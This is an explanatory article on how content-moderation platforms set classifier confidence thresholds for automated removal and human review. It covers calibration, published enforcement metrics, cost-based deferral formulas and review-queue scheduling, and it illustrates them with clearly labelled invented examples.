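# Classifier Confidence Thresholds and the Decline of Human Review in Content Moderation

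## How a classifier score leads to removal, human review or no action

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. The rules are written policies, such as Facebook's Community Standards or YouTube's Community Guidelines, that cover topics including hate speech, nudity, spam and incitement to violence. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software sorts them first. Much of that software consists of classifiers, which are statistical models that give each post a score, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to break a given rule. If the score is very high, the platform removes the post without human review. If it is low, the platform takes no action. Some of the posts with scores in between go to a human moderator, or reviewer, who decides.

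Human reviewers are expensive, the work harms many of them, and they sometimes cannot come to the office. A platform with fewer reviewers has to decide on uncertain posts by score alone, leave them up, or use something other than a person to judge them, and each option produces different mistakes.

### From a post to a score

Engineers train a classifier on past moderation decisions. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* gives the example of a social network that trains a model on posts its moderators have already identified as hate speech. The model then rates new posts by how closely they resemble the old ones. It also learns any habitual mistakes in the moderators' decisions. Classifiers do badly with sarcasm, jokes, cultural background, new slang and non-European languages, where the words alone are not enough to judge a post. *Content Moderation Techniques* also notes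 that researchers have found such systems flagging harmless speech by African Americans.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that acts on that prediction by deleting the post, showing it to fewer people or sending it to reviewers. In the simplest version, the separate system needs only two cut-off scores. If a post scores above the removal threshold, software removes it without a prior human decision, which is called automated removal. If it scores between the removal threshold and a lower review threshold, a range called the review band, it goes into a queue for a reviewer.

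### A million posts, with and without reviewers

Take 1,000,000 posts, one rule, a removal threshold of 0.95 and a review threshold of 0.50. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- 4,000 posts score above 0.95, and 3,880 of them break the rule.
- 10,000 posts score from 0.50 to 0.95, and 6,000 of them break the rule.
- 986,000 posts score lower, and 1,972 of them break the rule anyway.

That makes 11,852 rule-breaking posts, a little over 1% of the total. If reviewers read the whole review band and make no mistakes, they remove 6,000 posts and leave 4,000 up. With the 4,000 automated removals, the platform removes 10,000 posts, 9,880 of them correctly. The other 120 broke no rule and are wrongful removals, which statisticians call false positives and platforms often call "over-enforcement". The 1,972 rule-breaking posts that stay up are missed violations, also known as false negatives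 or under-enforcement. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 98.8%. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the platform removed, here 83.4%.

If the platform ends human review, it can either keep its removal threshold and leave up everything in the review band, or lower the threshold to 0.50 and remove all of it.

| Arrangement | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
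|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software above 0.95, reviewers from 0.50 to 0.95 | 10,000 | 120 | 1,972 | 98.8% | 83.4% |
| Software above 0.95, no reviewers | 4,000 | 120 | 7,972 | 97.0% | 32.7% |
| Software above 0.50, no reviewers | 14,000 | 4,120 | 1,972 | 70.6% | 83.4% |

Keeping the threshold at 0.95 adds no wrongful removals but quadruples the number of missed violations. Lowering it to 0.50 catches every violation the reviewers caught but also removes 4,000 harmless posts. Between these values, lowering the threshold reduces missed violations and increases wrongful removals, at a rate that depends on how well the classifier ranks violations above harmless posts. A platform's choice depends on how much each kind of mistake harms it and how many posts its remaining reviewers can check.

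The least realistic assumption here is that reviewers make no mistakes. If they judged 90% of violations and 90% of harmless posts correctly, they would remove 5,400 of the 6,000 violations in the band and 400 of the 4,000 harmless posts. Precision would fall to 94.7% and recall to 78.3%. Taken together, these results would still be far better than those of either arrangement without reviewers.

Platforms describe their systems in roughly these terms but never give the numbers. Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company kept a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. Below that threshold, Facebook might flag a post for review or limit its distribution, which is a fourth outcome besides removal, review and no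 action.

Removal and review can also overlap. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), summarising published accounts of Meta's practice, reports that some borderline posts enter the review queue after software has already removed them, depending on the type of post, its views and whether its score falls below a manually set threshold. The reviewer may now be software too. In language-model review, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, makes the decision instead of a person. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still make high-risk decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account.

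### Detection, removal and digital fingerprints

Automated detection covers many more posts than automated removal. In the invented example of a million posts, software detected all 14,000 that scored above 0.50 but automatically removed only 4,000. People decided the other 6,000 removals. The platform could therefore truthfully claim that software detected 100% of the posts it removed and that people made 60% of the removal decisions.

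Platforms seem to differ in how much they rely on human review. YouTube states that in most cases its automated systems only flag content, and a trained reviewer evaluates it before any action. At Meta, most removals happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. The two statements are not quite comparable, since YouTube's is about flagged items and Meta's is about removals. The platforms also handle user reports differently. YouTube acts on a user-flagged video only after a person has looked at it, while Meta lets software settle some reports, either by acting on the content or by leaving it up.

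Much automated removal involves no estimate of whether a post breaks a rule. When a platform removes a video for breaking a rule, software can compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, which is a short code that identifies the file. If someone uploads the file again, the hashes match and the platform blocks the upload. YouTube uses hashes this way to stop re-uploads. A match is very reliable evidence that the file is the same, but the software doesn't reassess whether the video breaks the rule. If a reviewer wrongly removed the first copy, the platform will therefore wrongly block later copies too.

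Exact matching fails when someone crops the picture, so platforms also look for near-copies, which reintroduces uncertainty. Meta illustrates this with an image of a misleading health headline and two near-copies. One is a screenshot of the image with a computer's menu bar along the top, which the software should catch. The other looks almost the same as the original, but two small word changes make the headline true. Matching too loosely removes the accurate version, potentially across millions of posts, but matching too strictly misses the screenshot.

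### When 0.8 means 80%

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the post breaks the rule only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 do break the rule. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, a paper mostly by Meta researchers, write this condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, where f(X) is the score and Y equals 1 for a positive case, here a violation. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, note that moderation scores are often uncalibrated, so a threshold of 0.42 may be high enough for detecting one kind of content and too low for another. With such scores, a platform that used a threshold of 0.95 for every rule would apply a different standard to each.

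Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error. To calculate it, evaluators sort posts into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of violations, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of posts. Zero means perfect calibration. On a single moderation dataset, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports errors from 0.034 for the best of eight models to 0.189 for the worst, so the same score can be nearly right from one model and about 19 percentage points off from another.

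Language models can also be overconfident when they act as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. A simple correction called temperature scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It converts a score to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted on labelled examples, and converts the result back. This doesn't change the ranking of the posts or move any score across 0.5, but it can move scores across a threshold like 0.95. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85, which in the invented system moves the post from automated removal to human review.

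A well-calibrated model can also classify poorly. The best-calibrated of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. These are small models, well behind the current frontier, and half of Hu's test items were harmful, whereas harmful posts are rare on a real platform. OLMo wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless items. At the same rates, it would flag roughly 97,000 harmless posts in the invented million to catch 5,400 violations. Ordinary posts would probably fare better, because benchmarks include deliberately tricky harmless items. Removal thresholds have to be so high because wrong flags can far outnumber correct ones when violations are rare.

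The meaning of a score also depends on what the classifier predicts. For years many researchers and websites used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rated text for toxicity. According to *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a Perspective score of 0.8 roughly means that 80% of users would call the text toxic. The score predicts readers' opinions, so a post can score 0.8 without breaking any rule.

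The clearest evidence that the same score can mean different things in different languages also comes from Perspective. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. A platform using a threshold of 0.7, which Perspective's documentation recommended, would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English. Across the thresholds they tried, the excess was typically more than fourfold. The translation is unlikely to have caused this by softening the insults, because Italian tweets hardly changed score when the team translated them the same way. A handful of exact score values also made up more than 10% of all the German results, which looks like a fault in the model rather than a feature of German conversation.

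An overall figure may not show this at all. In the earlier example, 97% of the 4,000 automated removals were correct. Suppose 3,600 of them are in English, and 3,564 of those (99%) break the rule. The other 400 are in a language for which the classifier had little training data, and 316 of those (79%) break the rule. The total is still 3,880 correct removals out of 4,000, but 84 of the 120 wrongful removals affect speakers of a language that accounts for a tenth of all removals.

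One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a machine-translation project that needed to check whether its translations added insults, ran a toxicity classifier on professionally written harmless sentences. It set the threshold for each language pair so that the classifier flagged about 5% of these sentences, and used one global threshold where it had no such sentences. Setting thresholds this way evens out false-alarm rates across languages, but it cannot even out the rates of missed toxic content, because measuring those requires toxic sentences.

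Tax and colleagues correct the scores themselves. Their method finds groups of cases, by country or age for example, in which the predictions run too high or too low, and adjusts them so that the scores are calibrated within each group, a property known as multicalibration. Meta uses the method on hundreds of models, and in tests on more than 120, it reduced calibration error for 86%. Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works for a particular language, so *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) recommends that classifier developers validate and report performance separately for every language they support.

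### What the published measures can show

Nobody has a table like the one above for real posts, because someone would have to read the 986,000 low-scoring posts, or a large sample of them, to fill in the missed violations. Platforms publish four partial measures, and readers can avoid most misreadings of them by knowing which mistake each one covers.

Precision comes closest to a direct count of wrongful removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples the content it acted on, has people label it again, and calculates the share that did break the rules. The sample includes only posts the platform acted against, so precision cannot capture missed violations. In the invented million, leaving the whole review band up lowers precision only from 98.8% to 97.0%, even though two thirds of the violations stay online.

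The error rate also depends on whether mistakes are counted as a share of all posts or only of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content. The same announcement, as quoted by Social Media Today, put precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram could have been mistakes. Both sets of figures can be true because most posts never come near removal. In the example of the hypothetical million posts, the worst arrangement wrongly removes 0.4% of all posts, but 29% of its removals are mistakes.

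Pooling precision across rules can also mislead. Each quarter, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts for spam but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so a single precision figure mostly reflects spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company therefore measures precision for each rule before estimating the total number of wrongful removals. Averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses a bug that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

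The overturn rate is the share of appealed removals that the platform reverses. People often read it as an error rate, and it isn't one, because only some users appeal and they are not a random sample. Let e be the true share of removals that were wrong, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and b the share of rightly removed posts whose authors appeal. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, then

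overturn rate = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

and this equals e only when a and b are the same. With reviewers in place, 120 of the 10,000 removals were wrong, an error rate of 1.2%. Suppose half of those 120 authors appeal, along with 5% of the rule-breakers. The platform gets 60 justified appeals and 494 unjustified ones, and overturns 10.8%. Now take the arrangement that removes everything above 0.50, where 29% of removals are wrong. If only 5% of the wronged authors bother to appeal, while 20% of the rule-breakers do (spammers can automate it), the overturn rate is 9.4%. The far worse system gets the better number.

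Appeals data has other gaps. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that some removals involving extreme safety concerns can't be appealed, and that Meta also restores posts when it finds a mistake itself, so a count of restored posts mixes successful appeals with Meta's own corrections. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has observed that such counts lack the detail of an internal audit. Facebook admitted to the Board that it kept separate error rates for moderators and automation, but refused to share them. Overturn rates also don't measure missed violations, because these figures don't include appeals against posts that were left up.

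Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that fall on rule-breaking posts. To estimate it, the platform samples views, whether or not anyone flagged the posts, and people label the content shown. If every post left up in the invented million drew the same number of views, and removed posts drew none, prevalence would be 0.20% with reviewers and 0.80% with the threshold at 0.95 and nobody in the review band. With the threshold at 0.50 and no reviewers, it would again be 0.20%, despite 4,000 extra wrongful removals, because prevalence doesn't measure those. Since prevalence is weighted by views, a platform can also lower it by showing suspect posts to fewer people, without removing any more of them.

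Even a large sample may contain very few cases of a rare violation, and Meta's *Prevalence metric* says that the company then publishes only an upper limit for prevalence. Meta's measure excludes private messages. YouTube's version, the Violative View Rate, excludes spam, and its confidence intervals do not account for human labelling errors. Such errors can be large enough to matter. On Instagram, measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that altered how people labelled the samples.

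Software is starting to do this work too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) combines random sampling with labels from a language model, and Meta plans to use AI tools in its own measurement. If similar models enforce a rule and label the sample, any violation that both fail to detect will also be missing from the prevalence figure.

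The proactive rate is the share of content acted on that the platform found before any user reported it. The calculation leaves out posts that nobody found, as Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) acknowledges, so high values, often above 95%, don't show that detection is nearly complete. If no user reports anything in the invented million, the rate is 100% under all three arrangements, including the one that leaves 67% of violations up. If users then report 1,000 of the violations that the staffed system missed, and the platform removes them, the rate drops from 100% to 91% even though more rule-breaking posts are gone. The rate also doesn't distinguish correct removals from wrong ones.

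The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to moderation. Meta gives the example of spammers who share ten million posts with the same malicious link. If software catches the link before users report it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, even though the technology hasn't changed. Meta has also changed how it counts posts that software detects first but users report before the platform acts. It used to count them as proactive, but now counts them as user-reported, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*.

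## How platforms decide which posts human reviewers see

The thresholds of 0.50 and 0.95 in the example of a million posts were arbitrary. A platform could calculate them instead if it could assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and to the use of a reviewer's time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) trace this approach to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classifiers that can decline to decide, at a fixed penalty. In moderation, that penalty is the cost of a human review.

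### What a review is worth

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, M the cost of a missed violation, W the cost of a wrongful removal and R the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers are always right. The platform then has three options for each post:

- Leaving it up has an expected cost of pM.
- Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)W.
- Sending it to a reviewer costs R, whatever p is.

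Review is cheaper than leaving the post up when R < pM, which means p > R/M. It is cheaper than removal when R < (1 − p)W, which means p < 1 − R/W. The review band therefore runs from R/M to 1 − R/W.

Suppose that a missed violation does 10 units of harm (M), a wrongful removal does 5 (W), and a review costs the equivalent of 0.5 (R). The platform then sends a post to a reviewer if its probability of breaking the rule is between 0.05 and 0.90. A post with a 4% chance of breaking the rule stays up because its expected harm, 0.4, is less than the cost of a review. If a review costs 2 instead, the range narrows to 0.20–0.60.

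| Cost of a review | Leave up if p is below | Review if p is between | Remove if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3.33 or more | 0.33 | no band | 0.33 |

The two ends of the band meet when R/M = 1 − R/W, or R = MW/(M + W), which is about 3.33 here. If a review costs more than that, no post is worth reviewing, and the platform needs only one threshold, W/(M + W), which is one third with these costs.

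That single threshold always lies inside the band it replaces, so by this reasoning a platform that loses its reviewers should split the old band in two. With the costs above and an original band of 0.05–0.90, it would remove posts scoring from 0.33 to 0.90 and leave up those scoring from 0.05 to 0.33. Wrongful removals and missed violations would both rise.

M and W also vary from post to post. A missed death threat does more damage than missed spam, and a missed violation does more damage if a million people see it than if ten do. If M is 100 instead of 10, review becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.005. If W is also ten times higher, because removing a widely read post by mistake silences more speech, the band runs from 0.005 to 0.99. A post that is spreading fast can therefore be worth reviewing even when it would make sense to ignore or automatically remove an obscure post with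 the same probability.

These limits are probabilities, so a platform whose scores aren't calibrated must convert them into scores. For example, if 90% of posts scored 0.97 break the rule, a limit of 0.90 becomes a removal threshold of 0.97. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes a network that runs every item through hundreds of classifiers, one for each group of policies. Each classifier would need its own conversion, based on a labelled sample that is small compared with the number of posts.

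### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers don't catch everything. Let c be the share of violations that they correctly remove and h the share of harmless posts that they correctly leave up. The expected cost of a review becomes R + p(1 − c)M + (1 − p)(1 − h)W, and comparing it with the other two options gives a new band:

from (R + (1 − h)W) / (cM + (1 − h)W) to (hW − R) / (hW + (1 − c)M)

With M at 10, W at 5, R at 0.5 and reviewers who are right 90% of the time on both kinds of post, the band shrinks from 0.05–0.90 to about 0.11–0.73. Even if review were free, the platform should still remove posts above 0.82 without it. Most posts at that level are violations, and the 10% of them that reviewers would wrongly clear do more damage than the few harmless posts that software would wrongly remove.

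The highest price worth paying for a review also falls, to (c + h − 1) × MW/(M + W), or 2.67 in this example. It is zero for reviewers who decide by coin flip. Cheaper reviewers may therefore raise total costs if they are less accurate. If halving the cost of a review to 0.25 lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, the band narrows further, to about 0.14–0.63.

A single accuracy figure for human reviewers is a simplification. In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and software, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) point out that moderation guidelines are vague and change often, and that a message may refer to events outside the platform. Posts in the middle of the band are probably harder than average for people too, so accuracy measured on a random sample of posts would overstate how well reviewers judge them.

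Reviewers' mistakes also affect the classifier. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) analyses systems in which the people who judge uncertain cases also supply the training labels. In its theoretical example, every expert is always right about one group and right only half the time about another. If 70% of the experts are biased against group A and 30% against group B, assigning cases at random gives 65% accuracy for group A and 85% for group B. Keswani and colleagues prove that, in this setting, further training on the experts' combined decisions doesn't reduce the gap.

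A moderation team that mostly misreads one dialect could have the same effect. The calibration check might not reveal the problem either, since a platform that tests its classifier against its own reviewers' labels measures how well the score predicts their decisions, including their mistakes. As a remedy, Keswani and colleagues propose using what is known about each expert's background to match experts with suitable cases from the start, before the system has learned which cases each expert handles well.

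### A limited number of reviewers

In practice, a platform has a set number of reviewers on shift, whereas the discussion so far assumed it could buy as many reviews as it wanted at a fixed price. According to Lykouris and Weng, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer per month. If each reviewer judged 500 posts a day for 20 days, together they would review 0.25% of the posts.

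The same formulas work for a fixed workforce if the platform raises R, the cost of a review, until the band contains no more posts than reviewers can read. Suppose the band from 0.05 to 0.90 contains 50,000 posts a day, but reviewers can read only 20,000. If the band from 0.20 to 0.60 contains 20,000, the platform should set R to 2, even if each review actually costs it 0.5. Losing staff therefore changes the thresholds in the same way as making every review more expensive. The posts that drop out of review are at the edges of the band, where a reviewer's decision was worth least.

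Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, calculated how accurate a system can be with a given amount of human review. They simulated 10,000 items at a time, with scores that mostly clustered near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds, running each pair 100 times. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. When half of the items came from the high-scoring cluster and people could review 20% of all items, the best pair reached an F1 score of about 0.93. More review raised the score by smaller and smaller amounts. Precision levelled off quickly, while recall kept rising gradually as people checked more borderline items.

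Muric and Minton then applied the procedure to scores from a working system that decides whether two records refer to the same thing. It reached an F1 score above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs reviewed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had no correct answers for those pairs. They calculated the F1 score by assuming that the system's probabilities were right and that reviewers never erred, so an overconfident system would have produced an equally high score.

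The share of posts that needs review depends heavily on how many scores fall in the middle. In a hypothetical set of one million posts, reviewers read only 1%, and the F1 score was 0.90. Without reviewers, the F1 score was 0.49 at a removal threshold of 0.95 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.50. Reviewing a small share of posts can make a large difference when violations are rare and many of them have uncertain scores.

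Platforms have an incentive to lower the removal threshold, which leaves fewer posts for human reviewers. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) lists "auto-deletion volume", the number of violating posts that algorithms delete without human review, among the measures of a moderation system. A team can raise this number just by lowering the threshold, but the measure doesn't count the harmless posts that are deleted as well.

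### Testing a change before making it

Reviewers aren't interchangeable, and posts don't arrive evenly through the day, so a change that looks manageable on average can overwhelm one queue. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to find such problems in advance. An experiment that applied the new setting to only some queues would be hard to interpret, because the same reviewers work on several queues and a change in one affects the others.

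QUEST is a simulator that replays past review work. It treats each request to review a piece of content as a job, so one post can generate several jobs if several people report it. For each job, it uses the arrival time, the classifier score, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and how the post's views grew over time. For each reviewer, it uses when they logged on and off and which languages and types of violation they could handle. It then runs the queues event by event, giving each simulated reviewer who becomes free the highest-priority job they are qualified to do. Engineers can change a setting, add jobs or remove reviewers and compare the outcome with what actually happened.

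The clearest result is from a small example with three queues and reviewers in Texas, India and the Philippines. Moving one queue to Texas raised the workload there by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, while reviewers had 1,660 hours available. The share of time they were busy rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from a job's arrival to its decision increased about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes).

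In the simplest textbook model of a queue, waiting time is inversely proportional to the share of time that workers are idle. Idle time in Texas fell from 59 hours to 7, which would make the wait about eight times longer under this model. When reviewers are nearly fully occupied, widening the review band slightly can therefore slow every decision in the queue, including those on the posts that most need one.

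Makhijani and colleagues also used QUEST to set thresholds for human checks of the classifier's decisions. In their case study, a simulated process regularly searched for content that software had flagged. It queued items for human validation based on their type, their views so far and whether their scores were below a threshold. To test a threshold change, the researchers replayed a market's past jobs under the old and new values and compared queue sizes and resulting errors. Misclassification of high-severity content fell as people validated a larger share of jobs. The paper doesn't disclose the size of the improvement, because its plots use simulated data and omit the values on the vertical axis.

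Replaying old jobs works best for thresholds close to those the platform has already used. If a new review threshold is much lower than before, the records may contain no human decisions on the extra posts, so the simulator has to estimate how many of them break the rule.

### Which post comes next

A post inside the review band may wait too long for the decision to be useful, so its place in the queue matters as much as its score. Facebook's system, as Makhijani and colleagues describe it, groups queues into segments by severity, content type and similar attributes. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a segment, then a queue within it, then a job. It can reorder jobs as new information arrives, for example when a post suddenly starts to spread.

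The simulator scores these choices by "review value", an estimate of how many bad experiences a review would prevent for the effort it takes. A simple version depends on predicted future views, the severity of the violation and review time. A one-minute check on a post about to reach 100,000 people can have a higher review value than a ten-minute check on a worse post that hardly anyone will see.

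Another formula multiplies predicted views by a weight for certain topics, in this case civic matters, health and COVID-19. With higher weights, reviewers covered more of the widely seen posts on those topics but fewer widely seen posts overall. In the simulation, a weight of 4 produced at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage with a modest loss elsewhere.

Under strict priority, reviewers always take the most important segment first, so a less important queue may never be reviewed. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict priority with a rule that reserved 40% of assignments for the segment with fewer valuable jobs, using 51 queues in one market. When reviewers were scarce, strict priority prevented more harm. With more reviewers, the split gave better results because they completed a better mix of jobs. The best ordering can therefore change when a platform cuts its review staff,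 even if the posts stay the same.

The best order for reviewing posts depends on whether they stay up while they wait. If a post is still up, the expected gain from reviewing it is pM before subtracting the reviewer's time, where p is the probability that it violates the rules and M is the harm that removing it would prevent. Among equally harmful posts, the most likely violations should therefore go first. If software has already removed the post, the gain is (1 − p)W, where W is the value of restoring a post removed by mistake, so the most likely mistakes should go first. Meta reportedly sends some borderline posts to reviewers after removing them. Ranking those posts by likelihood of violation would make the people whose posts were most likely removed by mistake wait longest.

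### Thresholds that respond to the queue

In a paper later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, Lykouris and Weng argue that a pair of fixed thresholds has two weaknesses, even when the platform knows the average harm of each type of post. First, the average can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose one type of post is always slightly harmless, while another is usually very harmless but occasionally terrible. The first type is closer to the borderline, but reviewers can prevent more harm by looking at the second. Fixed thresholds also ignore how busy reviewers are, so they send too many posts for review during a surge and too few when reviewers have time to spare.

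One model of content moderation divides time into short periods. When a post arrives, the software identifies only its type, then decides whether to leave it up for now and whether to add it to the review queue. At the end of each period, the software chooses a post from the queue for review. The chance that reviewers finish it depends on how many of them are working and how difficult the post is. Once they finish, they know exactly how harmful it is and correct the software's decision if necessary. A post does harm only while people are still viewing it, so a late review may prevent no harm.

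BACID, a proposed algorithm, compares the benefit of reviewing a post with the congestion the review would add. Let r be the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post and the software makes its best guess, and let ℓ be the number of periods for which people will view it. BACID adds the post to the queue if β × r × ℓ is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting, where β is a constant that sets how much congestion to tolerate. If β = 1 and r = 0.2, a post that people will view for 100 periods joins the queue when at most 20 posts of the same type are waiting, while one that they will view for five periods joins only when at most one is waiting. The review threshold in effect rises as the queue grows and falls as it empties.

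Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with a benchmark that has the same number of reviewers but no waiting within short windows of time. For policies that use only software or send every post to human reviewers, the loss beyond this benchmark can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays relevant. For BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that time. If posts stay relevant 100 times longer, this loss may grow a hundredfold under the simple policies and about tenfold under BACID.

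They also simulated 500,000 periods with two types of post and a workforce that repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two. On average, 0.6 posts arrived per period and reviewers could finish about 0.38. BACID's loss stayed close to the benchmark, while five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to current arrivals and staffing but not to the queue. The conditions were favourable to BACID because reviewers were perfect, there were only two types of post, and harm distributions were known in advance. The simulation shows that congestion can matter a great deal, but not how much a real platform would gain.

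A platform that doesn't know the distributions has to learn them from reviews, and posts that nobody reviews provide no labels. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, only posts of one type arrived for the first 5,000 periods. Half of them were harmful, and they built up a long queue. Then a second type began to arrive, 95% of it harmful. An algorithm that always worked on the longer queue never reviewed a single post of the second type, so it never learned that almost all of them should come down. Lykouris and Weng's solution is a separate queue for posts whose labels the software would learn most from. It holds one post at a time and takes priority over everything else.

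A platform that reviews only posts between its review and removal thresholds gets no new human labels for posts outside that range, so it can't tell if the classifier has become less accurate there. To check, reviewers have to spend some time on posts that, by the platform's own cost calculation, software should handle. With fewer reviewers, the platform has less time for both these checks and regular review, so a new form of abuse, or a new slang term that the classifier misreads, could go unnoticed for longer.

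### Choosing thresholds from data

Cost formulas need values for M and W, but few companies could agree on the cost of a wrongful removal. A common alternative is to set a minimum precision and automate as many decisions as possible without falling below it. Son and colleagues suggest using human moderators' precision as the minimum, so that software decides alone only where it is at least as precise as the moderators.

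Some platforms buy scores from an outside service. The service scores each post separately for features such as weapons, violence or the presence of children, and the platform combines these scores to decide whether the post breaks its rules. A children's site, for example, might act on a picture that shows a child and either a weapon or violence. When its rules change, the platform can combine the scores differently without retraining any classifier, but it needs a new set of thresholds.

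The TruSThresh method searches for all the thresholds together. It first converts each score to a rank, so that a classifier with unusually high scores doesn't distort the search. Then it repeatedly adjusts the thresholds to raise recall, applying a heavy penalty whenever precision falls below the target. The search takes a few seconds.

On a Korean hate speech dataset, with nine separate scores, the best version of TruSThresh automatically caught 94% of harmful posts at a target precision of 90%, 85% at a target of 95%, and 74% at a target of 97.5%. Raising the target from 90% to 97.5% therefore left more than four times as many harmful posts for people to find. A threshold of 0.5 for every score met the 90% target but not the stricter ones.

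Son and colleagues also tested the method on 23,596 moderation samples from Azar, a social app. At a precision of 98.5%, recall was 6.5% higher in relative terms than with thresholds chosen by moderation experts. Son and colleagues keep the actual recall confidential, but if the experts' thresholds had caught 50% of harmful content, the new ones would have caught about 53%. The gain is useful because it requires no new classifier, but it is far too small to replace a review team.

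In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Los Angeles company Zefr, compared the cost of a human review with the cost of a mistake. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of an error from the customers the company would lose because of it. By their estimate, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. The error estimate leaves out harm to the person who wrote the post or the people who saw it, unless that harm makes a customer leave.

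In Bachar and colleagues' system, a language model decides whether a post breaks a rule, and a second, much simpler model estimates the chance that the decision is correct. The second model uses the probabilities behind the answer, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the answer is inconclusive. An inconclusive answer can mean either that the evidence is insufficient or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues recommend sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the policy doesn't cover to improve it. They found that asking the language model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate.

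Researchers tested a method of selecting posts for human review, using English texts and short videos in 12 languages. They ran it with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The method sent 16–26% of the texts to people, depending on the language model, and 5–27% of the videos. With GPT-4o-mini on the texts, it escalated 148 items, compared with 331 for the best simple measure of confidence. The reported cost fell to $38, from $127 with no human review.

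That saving is probably much too high. The text test contained 150 errors and cost $127 without review, or about 85 cents per error. At a ratio of 0.64, each review costs about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone should cost about $80. The reported total is lower because the formula adds the cost of every error reviewers miss and also subtracts the cost of every error they catch, so it counts each caught error twice. Counting only the reviews and the remaining errors gives a total of roughly $120, a saving of about 5%.

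Chow's reasoning explains why there is so little to gain. Bachar and colleagues assign the same cost to both kinds of mistake, so M and W are both 1, and the band of posts sent to reviewers disappears once the review cost, R, exceeds 0.5. When R is 0.64, a review is worth its cost only if the language model's answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and reversing such an answer without a review would be cheaper. Human review makes sense in this framework only if it becomes cheaper or if the cost of a mistake includes more than lost customers.

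### What thresholds reveal about costs

Even research from inside the companies tends to leave out the numbers that would reveal a platform's thresholds. If a company published both thresholds, readers could use the formulas in reverse to infer its priorities. If reviewers are accurate and scores are calibrated, a review threshold of 0.50 implies that the platform weighs a missed violation twice as heavily as a review, and a removal threshold of 0.95 implies that it weighs a wrongful removal 20 times as heavily as a review. The platform in the example of a million posts was therefore treating one wrongful removal as seriously as ten missed violations. If it lost its reviewers but kept those priorities, it should lower its removal threshold to about 0.91. Keeping the threshold at 0.95 would make sense only if a wrongful removal were 19 times as bad as a missed violation.

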